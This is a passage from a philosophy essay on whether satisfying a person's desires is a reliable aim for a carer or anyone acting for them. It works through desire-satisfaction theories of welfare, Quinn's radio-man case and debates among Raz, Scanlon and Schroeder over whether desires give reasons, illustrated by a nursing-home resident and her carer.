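# Is satisfying people's desires a reliable aim for someone acting on their behalf?

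## Desires, reasons and acting on someone else's behalf

Parents, guardians, doctors, carers and governments all make decisions for other people. They often do this by finding out what the other person wants and bringing it about. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether getting what one wants is the same as faring well, and for about a century economists have based much of their thinking about welfare on the assumption that the two are at least close. For anyone acting on another's behalf, the practical question is whether the other person's desires are a safe aim.

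Suppose Margaret, who is 78 and has a lung disease, lives in a nursing home. She can no longer walk to the shop, so she asks Daniel, her carer, to buy her a packet of cigarettes.

Margaret has a desire, which means she wants something to be so. On most theories, that "something" is a state of affairs rather than an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might want to have a cup in front of her or to drink one, soon or merely some day, and these are four different states of affairs. Presumably only drinking it soon would satisfy her. Margaret's request is similarly open, since a packet in her drawer and a cigarette on the terrace tonight are different outcomes. On the most widely held theory, wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Rival theories explain wanting in terms of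 the pleasure a person takes in the prospect, or the prospect's seeming good to her.

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more. Margaret may prefer cigarettes to nicotine patches and patches to nothing. If she wants both to smoke and to breathe easily, her preference determines which she would give up for the other.

People want some things for their own sake (intrinsic desires) and others only as a means to something else (instrumental desires). If Margaret wants cigarettes only because she meets her one friend in the building at the smokers' bench, her desire is instrumental, so a standing invitation to tea with the friend would serve her just as well. Many desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. If Margaret also craves tobacco, she may wish that she didn't, which would be a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires.

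A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. Suppose Margaret wants her grandson to pass his exam. If he passes on Tuesday and she hears the news on Friday, her desire is satisfied on Tuesday, though she doesn't feel satisfied until Friday. A person can also feel satisfied without getting what they wanted. For example, Margaret might want tobacco but enjoy the herbal cigarettes that Daniel has put in a familiar packet.

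What Daniel should do depends on his reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, while a motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity counts in favour of it, and may also be why she acts. A corrupt minister might instead act because the tax will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but that fact is no reason for her, as minister, to introduce it. Similarly, Daniel might buy the cigarettes because Margaret will then stop ringing her bell, which explains the purchase but does little to support it. The fact that she will enjoy the evening counts in favour of buying them, and the fact that she will cough all night counts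 against it. What he ought to do depends on how such facts weigh against each other. It is much less clear whether her wanting the cigarettes is a further reason to buy them, in addition to the enjoyment and the company.

### The desire-satisfaction theory

According to the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. In the simplest version, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, not getting it is bad in itself, and stronger desires matter more in both cases. Most defenders count only intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. On this view, someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski there gains nothing from the snow if she has had to cancel her trip.

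The summative version of the theory adds everything up. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes the procedure: give each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, with the size of the number set by the intensity of the desire, and take the total. In symbols,

W = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

where s is the strength of a desire and v is +1 if the wanted thing comes about and −1 if it does not.

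Suppose, with invented numbers, that Margaret wants to smoke this evening (strength 6), to sleep without coughing (4) and to be at her granddaughter's wedding in June (8). If Daniel buys the cigarettes, and she coughs but still gets to the wedding, the total is 6 − 4 + 8 = 10. If he refuses, the total is −6 + 4 + 8 = 6. So, as far as her welfare goes, he should buy them. But if smoking now would put her in hospital in June, buying them yields 6 − 4 − 8 = −6, and refusing, still at 6, is far better. Her desire to smoke gets no extra weight because she has voiced it. Heathwood reasons the same way about a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has become allergic to cherries. Eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because it frustrates so many of his other desires.

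Weighing desires by strength assumes that their strengths are comparable, and it is not obvious what strength is. The usual answer is that the stronger of two desires is the one a person would act on if she could not have both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent's readiness to act for a child's good varies with tiredness and mood. It seems odd to conclude that a sleepy parent cares less about the child. Defenders also disagree about whether a desire held for ten years should count for more than an equally strong one held for an afternoon.

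Under the formula, a desire that Margaret does not have neither adds to her total nor subtracts from it. Someone could therefore raise her total either by bringing about more of what she wants or by getting her to want more of what she will have anyway. Parfit's best-known objection to the summative theory, the case of an addictive drug, uses the second method.

Versions of the desire theory differ in which desires they count. The actual-desire version counts the desires a person has, no matter how little she knows about what she wants. The informed version counts the desires she would have if she knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, other than facts about what is good or bad. The global version counts only desires about her life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. It excludes particular cravings but would count Margaret's wish to spend her last years as a non-smoker,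 if she has one.

Much of the theory's appeal comes from its respect for the person's own view. It is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The theory also explains why being deceived seems bad even when it feels fine. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience she likes, such as that of writing a great novel. If she wanted to write a novel, her desire is unsatisfied, because she has only had the experience of writing one. A theory on which only pleasure matters has trouble explaining why this is bad for her.

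The other attraction was that desires seemed measurable, which is largely why the theory spread. Before the twentieth century it had few outright defenders. Plato gave a version of it to Callicles, whom Socrates opposes in the *Gorgias*. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire. Heathwood credits Henry Sidgwick with what may be the first thorough discussion. Sidgwick thought the theory more promising if it appealed to what a person would desire with perfect foresight, but he did not accept even that version. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he wanted to relate those states to sums of money and could see no way to do so except through people's desires. Later economists stopped referring to states of consciousness and relied on desires alone. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that in judging what is good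 for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Philosophers such as Richard Brandt, Peter Singer and R. M. Hare defended related views in the same decades.

Economists' views of what they were measuring have a parallel history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces it from Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in 1909 that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should therefore only rank alternatives. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without any reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, but the habit of inferring preferences from choices remained. Welfare economists still commonly assume that choices are a reliable guide to preferences and use preference satisfaction as their standard of welfare, according to Fumagalli's *Preferences versus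 opportunities* (2022), although several economists and philosophers have recently attacked that standard.

The theory gained less measurability than it may seem. The summative formula needs the strengths of desires, and a ranking gives only their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to recover magnitudes from a sufficiently rich and consistent set of preferences. But the resulting scale has a conventional zero and unit, like the Celsius scale, and each set of preferences gets its own scale. An economist can use it to compare how much Margaret, as she is, cares about the wedding and about tonight's cigarette, but not to compare Margaret with her craving satisfied and a Margaret who never had the craving. A helper who can influence what she wants needs that second comparison.

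### What "reliable target" can mean

Here, a helper's target is the quantity that the helper tries to increase. The question of whether desire satisfaction is a reliable target combines at least three questions, and a person can give them different answers without contradiction.

Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, denies that satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well, even when those preferences are rational and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* endorses an argument for the same conclusion that goes back to Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think doing so is worthwhile, and the theory that satisfying desires is what makes a life go well seems to reverse that order. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, answers a series of objections,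 including that nobody could feasibly reconstruct what a person would want if fully informed, but grants that significant conceptual and practical difficulties remain.

A more modest claim is that a person's desires are good evidence of their welfare, which may itself consist in something else, such as health, friendship or enjoyment. Hausman and McPherson (2009) rest their defence of welfare economics on this claim in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They argue that preferences are reliable indicators when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them. These conditions can hold for one part of a person's life and fail for another. Margaret knows far better than Daniel what an evening without a cigarette is like. But her doctor is the better judge of her lungs, and sixty years of smoking may have made her a poor judge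 of how she would feel after three months without tobacco.

*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), a critical note, objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are accurate enough as evidence of welfare, or at least the best evidence available. This objection seems right, but showing this is difficult. Checking how well preferences track welfare requires some independent way to assess welfare, and the evidential approach was attractive partly because it was supposed to work without a theory of what welfare is.

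Satisfied desires are ordinarily good evidence that people are better off, but they may stop being good evidence when someone tries hard to satisfy them and can change the desires themselves. A thermometer is good evidence of a room's temperature until someone who wants a high reading heats it. Suppose Margaret's nursing home pays staff a bonus based on the share of residents' wishes they fulfil. Daniel can earn it by fulfilling more wishes, or by talking residents out of difficult wishes and into wanting whatever is already on the trolley. Both raise the share of fulfilled wishes, but only the first gives much reason to think the residents are better off.

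Even when nobody is steering their desires, people who cannot get what they want sometimes come to want what they can get. Heathwood counts this among the troubles for the theory, along with desires that advertisers have planted. Anyone who answers yes to the constitutive question in its simplest form has to say that planting a desire and then satisfying it is a real benefit, and therefore that Daniel's second method cheats nobody. Most people find that hard to accept. An evidential defender also has a problem, because the evidence that a person's wants track her good comes from conditions in which nobody was adjusting those wants to raise the score.

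### Acting for another person

When Margaret could still walk to the shop, she mostly did not have to work out what she wanted, but Daniel does. He has her words, her face and her past choices to go on, and these do not fully describe what she wants. Someone who asks for tea and gets stale tea can fairly say this is not what she wanted, even though she never mentioned freshness. Similarly, if what Margaret misses is the bench and the friend, Daniel would be interpreting her request poorly by buying her a packet of cigarettes.

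Daniel also has to decide which of Margaret's desires he is responsible for helping to satisfy. People want their team to win and want to live in a just world, and Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, observes that the range of such desires makes it harder to maintain that satisfying them is good for the person who has them. Parfit gives an extreme case. He meets a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, strongly wants him to recover and never sees him again. Later, unknown to Parfit, the stranger is cured. It is implausible that the cure makes Parfit's own life go better. Likewise, if Margaret wants her savings to go to her son now, while she could still use them, a helper who arranges it carries out her wishes but may leave her worse off. Daniel therefore needs to know whether he has taken on the job of doing what she wants or what is good for her.

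Daniel can also change her desires, by leaving nicotine patches by her bed or remarking on how the man next door wheezes. People work on their own desires in similar ways, but Daniel is changing someone else's, and he gains some of the convenience. Not all such influence is suspect. If he explains what another winter of smoking would do to her lungs and she stops wanting to smoke, he has changed her desires just as an advertiser would, yet defenders of the informed version would count the change as an improvement. Some standard has to separate acceptable influence from suspect influence, and the sum of satisfied desires can't be that standard because it can go up in both cases.

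Finally, Daniel owes Margaret some say. Even if he were certain that smoking was bad for her on every theory of welfare, it would not follow that he may stop her. A theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and a person could combine a very demanding view of the good life with a strict ban on interfering in anyone else's. Nor does her having a say mean that he must run the errand, since he can leave her free to smoke without fetching the cigarettes. Her request matters to him both as evidence of what would be good for her and as a decision about her own evening. Even if her doctor persuaded him that it was worthless as evidence, it would still matter as her decision.

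## The man who turns on radios, and whether a desire gives a reason

Daniel knows that Margaret wants a cigarette. Many philosophers think that wanting something always gives a person some reason to get it. If they are right, Daniel knows one thing in favour of going to the shop before he finds out what smoking does for her. The American philosopher Warren Quinn disagreed, and most discussions of the question now start from a case he invented.

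In *Putting Rationality in its Place*, which appeared in a 1993 collection of his papers, Quinn imagines that he is in an odd state. Whenever he sees a radio that is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He doesn't do this to hear anything or as a means to something else he wants. The state is only a disposition to turn on radios.

Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a slight one when a radio is within reach and turning it on would have no downside for him. The state might causally explain why he turned on a particular radio, but it does not make doing so sensible.

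*Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, by Smithies and Weiss, fills in the case so that the man acts intentionally and doesn't just have a tic. He goes into a room because he believes there is a radio in it, and he stays out if he believes that the radio is wired to explosives. Quinn is wrong if the man's desire gives him even a slight reason to turn on radios, even if he has far better ways to spend his afternoon. The question is what makes sense for him given what he knows, which may differ from what a perfectly informed adviser would tell him to do.

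The argument runs as follows.

1. On a widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about.
2. The radio man is disposed in this way to turn on radios, and there is nothing more to his state.
3. His state gives him no reason to turn on radios.
4. So a desire, in this sense of the word, does not by itself give a person a reason to act.

The conclusion applies to only one sense of "desire". Quinn said he was not at all sure whether the radio man has a desire, but he was sure that the man's state gives him no reason to act, whatever we call it. But if Margaret's ordinary desire for a cup of tea is the same type of state, any reason she has to drink the tea must come from something the radio man lacks, such as enjoyment.

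The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and Smithies and Weiss complain that Quinn asserts it without argument, so they try to supply one. Suppose the radio man asks himself why he is turning on radios. He doesn't feel like listening to anything, he doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and it helps nobody. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. It seems he could only conclude that nothing does. Smithies and Weiss then add the principle that a person has a reason to do something only if reflection alone would make it rational for her to believe that she has one. The radio man would have to discover his disposition by watching what he does, and even then he would have no grounds for thinking that it counted in favour of anything.

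They support the principle with a case about belief. The philosopher Ned Block imagined someone who is blind in part of his visual field but whose unconscious vision reliably gives him true beliefs about what is there. Unless he has evidence that these beliefs are reliable, he seems to have no reason to hold them. The parallel is fair, but it doesn't make the argument independent of Quinn's intuition. When the radio man judges that his disposition gives him no reason to act, he is accepting premise 3 in his own case, and a philosopher who thinks that dispositions do give reasons will say that he has overlooked one. In Quinn's favor, though, it is hard to say what he has overlooked.

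### Raz and Scanlon on why wanting adds nothing

Quinn concluded that a person has a reason to act only if she thinks that what she is inclined to do is good in some way, or will lead to something good or away from something bad. Joseph Raz, a moral and legal philosopher, held a similar view and used it to argue that desires in general do not give reasons. Chang reconstructs Raz's argument in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*

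Raz divides desires into two kinds. Some are urges, which "attack us" and are not under our control. Chang compares acting on an urge to a drinks machine releasing a can after taking a dollar. Nothing about the machine's state makes releasing the can sensible. All other desires, according to Raz, depend on a belief that the object is valuable in some way. These desires need not involve any feeling. Someone can want to finish the holiday shopping because she thinks it worth doing, without being drawn to it. If she stopped thinking it worth doing, she would stop wanting to do it.

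Raz then asks what a desire of this second sort could add to the reasons a person already has. Suppose Margaret wants to go to her granddaughter's wedding because she will enjoy it and because her granddaughter will be glad to see her. Daniel can list both as reasons to book a taxi. If he also lists the fact that she wants to go, he counts those reasons twice, since they are why she wants to go.

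This is persuasive about the wedding. But Raz moves from Margaret's belief that something is worth having to the conclusion that it is, and she could be mistaken. If she wants a copper bracelet because she believes it will cure her arthritis, there is no cure to count even once. Chang suggests that Raz would close this gap by refusing to separate the facts about reasons too sharply from what a rational person has to believe about them. Perhaps he doesn't need to close it, because a desire that rests entirely on a mistake about copper looks like a poor source of reasons to buy the bracelet.

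His division of desires is easier to attack. Chang describes a diabetic who wants a piece of chocolate cake, although he knows that he dislikes chocolate cake and that one bite would put him in a fatal coma. He does not believe that the cake is worth having, but his desire is not a compulsion either, and his state is a familiar one. Margaret may well want her cigarette in the same way. Chang thinks that such desires share a feeling of attraction, and that this feeling can give a reason.

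Raz himself allowed an exception. Suppose a woman can have a pear or a banana and has no more reason to take one than the other. Raz concedes that if she wants the banana but takes the pear, she acts irrationally, so her want functions as a reason, though a "very peculiar" one. Chang replies that this can't be the sort of want Raz has described, because the woman believes the two fruits are equally worth having, and that belief cannot favour the banana.

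Thomas Scanlon's account of desire in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) allows for cases like the diabetic's. In the sense he considers closest to the ordinary one, a person wants something when their attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in its favour. His example is a man who keeps reading advertisements for new computers. The man dwells on what the latest models can do, and these features strike him as reasons to buy one. But his old computer works well, he needs none of the new features, and he believes he has no reason to buy anything. Chang compares this to a straight stick half under water, which still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

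Scanlon asks how a tendency to see reasons could give the man a reason when he believes there are none. Any reason he has to buy the computer will be that he would enjoy having it or would write his papers faster, not that he wants it. In his *Précis of what we owe to each other* (2003), Scanlon claims more generally that desires "almost never" provide reasons. The "almost" allows for cases such as his walk to the office, where he sometimes chooses a route just because he feels like it.

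*Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel 2002) points out that Scanlon once saw no problem with the idea that anyone with a desire has a reason to do what will fulfil it. Quinn's case of the radio man played a large part in his new account. The radio man sees nothing good about a radio being on, and Scanlon thinks this is why the man's urge seems so bizarre and so unlike ordinary wanting.

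Copp and Sobel doubt that ordinary wanting requires thoughts about reasons. A baby wants its mother to pick it up before it has any concept of a reason, and a cat wants things without ever acquiring that concept. They also think that a man could have all the thoughts Scanlon describes without the desire. He might be plagued by thoughts about the merits of new computers, yet insist that he doesn't want one and wishes the thoughts would stop. I think these objections succeed against Scanlon's account as a theory of desire in general, but they do much less to undermine his view of reasons. The baby's mother has a reason to pick it up, namely that this will comfort it, whichever theory of infant desire is right.

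### The view that reasons come from desires

On the opposing view, often called Humean after David Hume, what a person has reason to do depends on what she cares about. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes two versions. In one, Margaret has a reason to do something if and only if it might help fulfil one of her present desires. In the other, she has a reason if and only if she would be motivated to do it if she knew the relevant facts and deliberated in some way. Smithies and Weiss list Bernard Williams, Donald Hubin and Mark Schroeder among the defenders of desire-based theories, and Chang adds Richard Brandt. Parfit thought all these theories were mistaken, but he acknowledged that they were the most widely accepted and that economists and other social scientists often define rationality in terms of them.

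A desire-based theory gives the obvious explanation of why Margaret has a reason to find out the times of the trains to the wedding and the man in the next room has none: she wants to be there and he doesn't care. It also makes sense of how reasons can move people. If someone told Margaret that she had a reason to learn Latin, although it connected with nothing she cared about and wouldn't interest her however long she thought about it, she might wonder in what sense the reason was hers. Many desire-based theorists also don't need to posit separate facts about what is worthwhile, because they think that to say Margaret has a reason is just to say something about her motivation, which a psychologist could in principle study.

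A desire-based theory of reasons differs from the desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing. Someone could hold that all reasons come from what is good, and also that what is good for Margaret is getting what she wants. Her desires would then affect her reasons, but only by affecting what is good for her. Chang sets this possibility aside because the dispute is about whether a desire gives a reason simply by being a desire.

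Their opponents, value-based theorists, think that reasons come from facts about what is worth doing or having. Parfit says the two camps recommend the same actions in most cases, because most of what people want is worth having in some way. Value-based theorists can also consider how a desire affects the person who has it. If Margaret gets her cigarette she may be pleased, and if she doesn't she may be miserable or unable to think about anything else. She would have none of these reasons without the desire, but the reasons are the pleasure or misery it leads to, not the desire itself.

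The camps disagree about what makes one reason stronger than another. On most desire-based theories, a stronger desire gives a stronger reason, whereas Parfit thought the strength of the reason depends on how good it would be to fulfil the desire. So if Margaret's craving on a bad night is stronger than her wish to be well in June, a theorist who goes by her present desires will tend to favour the cigarette, while Parfit would ask how much good the cigarette would do. Parfit thought their deepest disagreement was about whether people have reasons to want things. He would say that Margaret has a reason to want to be well in June, and he later argued for this kind of reason with the case of someone indifferent to future agony. On a desire-based theory, reasons start from what she wants, so nothing can count in favour of her most basic desires except other desires.

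### Can a defender of desires answer Quinn?

A desire-based theorist could adopt the version that appeals to deliberation and say that the radio man would lose his disposition if he thought it over. Perhaps he would, but Quinn can also imagine a man whose disposition survives any amount of information and reflection, and that man seems to have no more reason to turn on radios than the first.

Smithies and Weiss prefer to say that the radio man has no desire. They claim that every basic desire, one a person does not have for any further reason, gives a reason to act. Since the radio man's state is not derived from anything else he wants and gives him no reason, it cannot be a desire. They think he lacks any disposition to feel drawn to turning radios on, or averse to leaving them off. If he did feel drawn to it for its own sake, he would have some reason to do it.

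This saves the link between desire and reasons, but it sounds strange to insist that the radio man doesn't want to turn on radios when he goes from room to room, quite intentionally, turning on one after another. Copp and Sobel compare him with an ex-smoker who says, during a craving, that he has no desire for a cigarette. They take the ex-smoker to mean that he does not endorse his desire. Smithies and Weiss also have to recognise a broader class of states that motivate people without being desires, and nobody could tell these from desires by looking at what people choose.

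Smithies and Weiss also have to accept reasons that most people would deny. Donald Davidson once imagined a man with a yen to drink a can of paint. If feeling drawn to something is enough to give a reason, he has a reason to drink it. Smithies and Weiss agree that he does, but say the reason is outweighed if he knows the paint will make him ill. Jonathan Dancy thinks he has none, because wanting to do something silly does not make it any less silly. More generally, Smithies and Weiss's argument assumes that every basic desire gives a reason, which Parfit and Scanlon deny. The argument may satisfy someone who already accepts that assumption and wants to know what desires must be like for it to be true, but it gives Parfit no reason to accept it.

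One could instead reject premise 3 and say that the radio man has a reason, but a very weak one, which we perhaps mistake for none. Someone who says there is no reason to drink paint may only mean that there is no reason good enough to act on. Schroeder has argued that such negative judgments should not carry much weight in a theory.

Calling the reason weak helps less than it seems to. When nothing counts against turning on a radio, even the slightest reason is enough, so Quinn's radio man would be making a mistake if he left the radios alone on a free afternoon. It is also doubtful that a desire-based theorist can keep the reason weak. Suppose the disposition becomes so strong that the man leaves his daughter's birthday dinner to turn on a radio next door. If stronger desires give stronger reasons, he now has a strong reason to leave, but he seems to have as little reason as ever. The theorist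 could say that the weight of the reason depends on something other than the strength of the desire. But if it depends on how much good comes of fulfilling the desire, she has accepted Parfit's view.

Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, makes a better case for giving the radio man a reason. He thinks we are puzzled because the man turns on radios for the sake of turning them on. But people often do things for their own sake. Someone may follow a bird's flight with no wish to learn anything about birds, and her desire to follow it is enough to explain what she is doing. Pineda-Oliva then imagines a man with a disposition to be in noisy places. When this man enters a quiet room, he turns on a radio, opens the window to let in the traffic noise, or starts singing. Few would object to saying that he wants noise. Pineda-Oliva likens a radio man who protests that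 he hates turning on radios to an addict who says she detests the drug while she is taking it. The addict wants the drug but also wants not to want it.

All of this supports the claim that the radio man has a desire, but it gives less support to the claim that he has a normative reason. Pineda-Oliva claims that the man has a reason at least in the sense in which desires rationalise the actions they cause. But we can know exactly what someone is aiming at without knowing anything in its favour. The corrupt finance minister's tax made sense in that way too. Pineda-Oliva also grants that the bird-watcher may well see some good in following the bird, while the radio man sees none in turning on radios, and Quinn would say that this is the difference that matters.

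Copp and Sobel think that the case is under-described. The man's arm might shoot out and turn the knob whenever he passes a radio, much as some people salivate when they pass a hot-dog stand. A Humean can agree that this is not a desire. Wanting something normally includes thinking about it, planning how to get it and objecting when someone gets in the way. If the radio man does all this, Copp and Sobel find it as plausible that he wants to turn on radios as that a baby wants a cuddle. They suspect that we resist this conclusion because it is so odd for a grown man to have a basic desire about radios.

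They are right that a bare twitch would prove nothing, so the version in which he avoids explosives is the better one to discuss. But suppose we give him everything they ask for. He keeps a map of the radios in his street, lies awake working out how to reach the ones upstairs, and complains when a neighbour removes a fuse. Nothing about a radio that is on appeals to him, and he would not miss the disposition if he woke up without it. I find it natural to say that this man wants to turn on radios, but I still can't see anything in favour of his doing it. A cuddle comforts the baby, but turning on a radio does nothing comparable for him. So a richer account of dispositions may settle whether the man has a desire, which Quinn left open, without affecting premise 3.

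The remaining option is to replace the dispositional theory, for instance with the view that to want something is for it to appear good. On that view, the radio man does not want to turn on radios, because nothing about them appears good to him, so his case does not show that some desires give no reason. Pineda-Oliva objects that theories of this kind cannot explain why desires usually end when people know they have got what they wanted. Someone who wants to talk to her boss about a raise will stop wanting to once she has done it, although having the talk may seem as good an idea as ever. The dispositional theory can explain this, because people are not disposed to bring about what they believe has already happened.

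A desire-based theorist who says that wanting something consists in its appearing good has a further problem. The reason to pursue the thing then seems to come from whatever is good about it, so Raz's complaint about double counting applies again. If she leaves any favourable view of the object out of her account of desire, her theory implies that the radio man has a reason to turn on radios, and if she includes one, the desire may contribute nothing of its own. A feeling of attraction looks like the best middle option, which is why so much of the later debate has been about liking and feeling drawn to things. I think Quinn's case refutes the claim that being disposed to pursue something is enough to give a person a reason to pursue it, though it does not refute every theory on which desires give reasons.

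### A helper who sees only behaviour

Suppose another resident, Arthur, can no longer speak and turns on every radio he passes. Every day he gets out of his chair to do it, despite a bad hip, and pushes past anyone in the way. Daniel has excellent evidence that Arthur is strongly disposed to turn on radios. If Daniel wanted to satisfy as many of Arthur's desires as possible, he could go round the building each morning switching the radios off so that Arthur could switch them on again.

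Daniel has not yet seen anything that shows this would do Arthur any good. Arthur may love dance music, he may be frightened of silence, or he may be like Quinn's man. His effort doesn't show which, because he could make the same trips past the same people in each case, and a compulsion can be as persistent as a love of music. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, concludes that if the man has no reason to turn on radios, doing so doesn't benefit him either, so only wants that involve genuine attraction should count towards wellbeing.

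Daniel therefore needs to find out what Arthur gets from the radios. He can watch whether Arthur stays to listen, whether he changes the station, and how he behaves in a room without a radio. What Daniel should do depends on what he finds. If silence frightens Arthur, Daniel should leave a radio on all day, even though Arthur would then have fewer radios to turn on. If Arthur is merely distressed when people stop him, Daniel has a reason to let him carry on, but only to relieve the distress, and something else might relieve it better.

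People who go to a lot of trouble for something usually see some good in it, so Daniel can reasonably begin by assuming that Arthur does. But he would be relying on what people are generally like, and a stronger disposition in Arthur would not by itself make the assumption safer. With Margaret, he can at least ask what she gets out of a cigarette.

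## How liking to dance changes a person's reasons without being one of them

Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley can't stand it. The dancing seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. The American philosopher Mark Schroeder built his book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) around this example. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), he points out that he has told us only one difference between the two men, which is what they like. So that difference, or another psychological difference that usually comes with it, must explain why their reasons differ.

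Perhaps Ronnie's reason to go is that there will be dancing, and his liking to dance makes this a reason for him without being a reason itself. If desires generally work this way, Daniel needs to know what Margaret wants in order to know what he has reason to do for her, but he shouldn't count her wanting something as a point in its favour.

### Facts that count and facts that let them count

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has names for these roles. A favourer is a fact that counts in favour of doing or believing something. An enabler is a fact that must hold for a favourer to count, but doesn't itself count. An intensifier makes a favourer count for more, and an attenuator makes it count for less.

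In 3:16 AM's *Ethics without principles*, Dancy gives the example of a gun found in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to believe that he is guilty. The gun doesn't look planted. This isn't further evidence of guilt, since nobody would suspect a butler merely because no one had framed him. But if the gun did look planted, finding it in his cupboard would be a reason to believe him innocent.

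At the party, the dancing is the favourer and Ronnie's liking for it is the enabler. If the hall is about to close for the winter, the fact that this is the last chance to dance until spring is an intensifier. It strengthens Ronnie's reason but doesn't affect Bradley, who has no reason for it to strengthen. If Ronnie has danced every night this week and is getting tired of it, that is an attenuator.

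The labels fit, but they don't prove that the liking is only an enabler. Taking the facts away one at a time won't settle it, because Ronnie has no reason to go without the dancing and none without the liking. The two facts together could therefore be his reason, which Schroeder calls the No Background Conditions view. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Slaves of the Passions*, his main argument against it starts from the claim that when someone deliberates well, the things she is thinking about are her reasons. Joe, who wants a coffee, can decide to go to the Mill just by thinking that there is coffee there. He doesn't have to think about his desire, so it isn't part of his reason.

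The reviewer admires the book but is not persuaded by this argument. If Joe reminds himself each morning that he likes coffee, he is wasting time, but he isn't reasoning badly. People who explain a fire usually mention the spark and leave out the oxygen, because oxygen is nearly always present. They would mention the oxygen if it were scarce and sparks were common. Joe may likewise leave his desire out of his reasoning because it is too obvious to mention. Someone else working out what Joe has reason to do would naturally consider that he likes coffee.

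Because Daniel is acting for Margaret, he always has to think about whether she likes dancing, as well as where there is some, when he plans an outing for her. But this doesn't make her liking it a reason in favour of going. A detective might spend a week establishing that nobody planted the gun, but that wouldn't be evidence that the butler fired it. What people think about seems a poor guide to which facts are their reasons, whichever side of the debate appeals to it.

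Daniel doesn't need to decide whether Margaret's liking for dancing is a condition of the reason to go to the dance or part of it. Either way, the dancing and her liking for it are not two separate points in favour of going. If he counted both when comparing the dance with a trip to the sea, he would be counting the same reason twice, which Raz warned against.

A liking isn't worth acquiring just because it would turn something into a reason. If Bradley came to like dancing, he would have a reason to go to the party, but that alone gives him no reason to take dance lessons. Any reason to take them must come from something else, such as the fun he would have.

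### Other ways in which a desire matters

Ronnie's desire to dance is also a sign, though an imperfect one, that he will enjoy himself. Chang repeats Scanlon's example of someone who enjoys exercise even though her friends have to drag her to the gym. Smithies and Weiss describe the opposite case, in which someone longs to taste a durian, a strong-smelling tropical fruit, but would find the flavour unpleasant. In both cases, the person's reason to exercise or to taste the fruit depends on whether she would enjoy it.

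An unsatisfied desire can also give someone a reason to satisfy it by making her miserable or distracting her, as Margaret's craving might. Chang reports that Parfit called such reasons "indirect". A man might have no reason to get a haircut for its own sake, but have an indirect one if wanting one kept him from his work. And if the idea of wearing a pink jumpsuit fills someone with glee, the glee is a reason to wear it.

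A desire can also be evidence of a reason. If Ronnie, who knows every club in town, is set on going to one that Daniel has never heard of, there is probably something good about it. Scanlon thinks a person's own attractions can be evidence for her in the same way. Someone who keeps feeling drawn to philosophy has some evidence that she has reason to take it up.

Scanlon suggests that a desire can be a condition for a pursuit to be worthwhile for a particular person. There are many valuable ways to spend a life, and nobody can follow them all. He thinks he has good reason to choose only among those that he is drawn to. He has a good reason to be a philosopher because philosophy is a worthwhile way to spend his life and it appeals to him. Someone just as clever who found philosophy tedious might have no such reason, although philosophy is no less valuable. But an attraction gives someone such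 a reason only if the pursuit is worthwhile. Being drawn to a life of counting blades of grass does not make the counting worthwhile.

These possibilities call for different kinds of help. If Margaret's wish for an outing matters because she would enjoy it, another outing she would enjoy as much will do. If it matters because she will fret until she goes, Daniel could also help by distracting her. If it is evidence that the place is pleasant, he can go and look, and after that her wish adds little evidence. But if the outing is to a choir, and singing is worthwhile for her because she cares about it, he can't substitute a pottery class she is indifferent to, even an excellent one.

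Copp and Sobel object that this list still relies on desires. Enjoying something seems to involve liking the experience while it lasts, which is a kind of wanting. If so, a reason that comes from enjoyment comes from a desire. Chang replies that a reason can depend on something without having its source there. A person must exist to desire anything, but we don't conclude that her existence is the source of her reasons. This is a fair reply to the claim that every reason that needs a desire must come from one, but it leaves open whether the liking is part of what makes enjoyment good.

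### What still divides Schroeder from Scanlon

Schroeder and Scanlon can agree that the dancing is Ronnie's reason and that his liking for it is not. They disagree about how far down desires go. Tanyi, in *Reason and Desire*, quotes Schroeder's definition, which in slightly plainer words is this:

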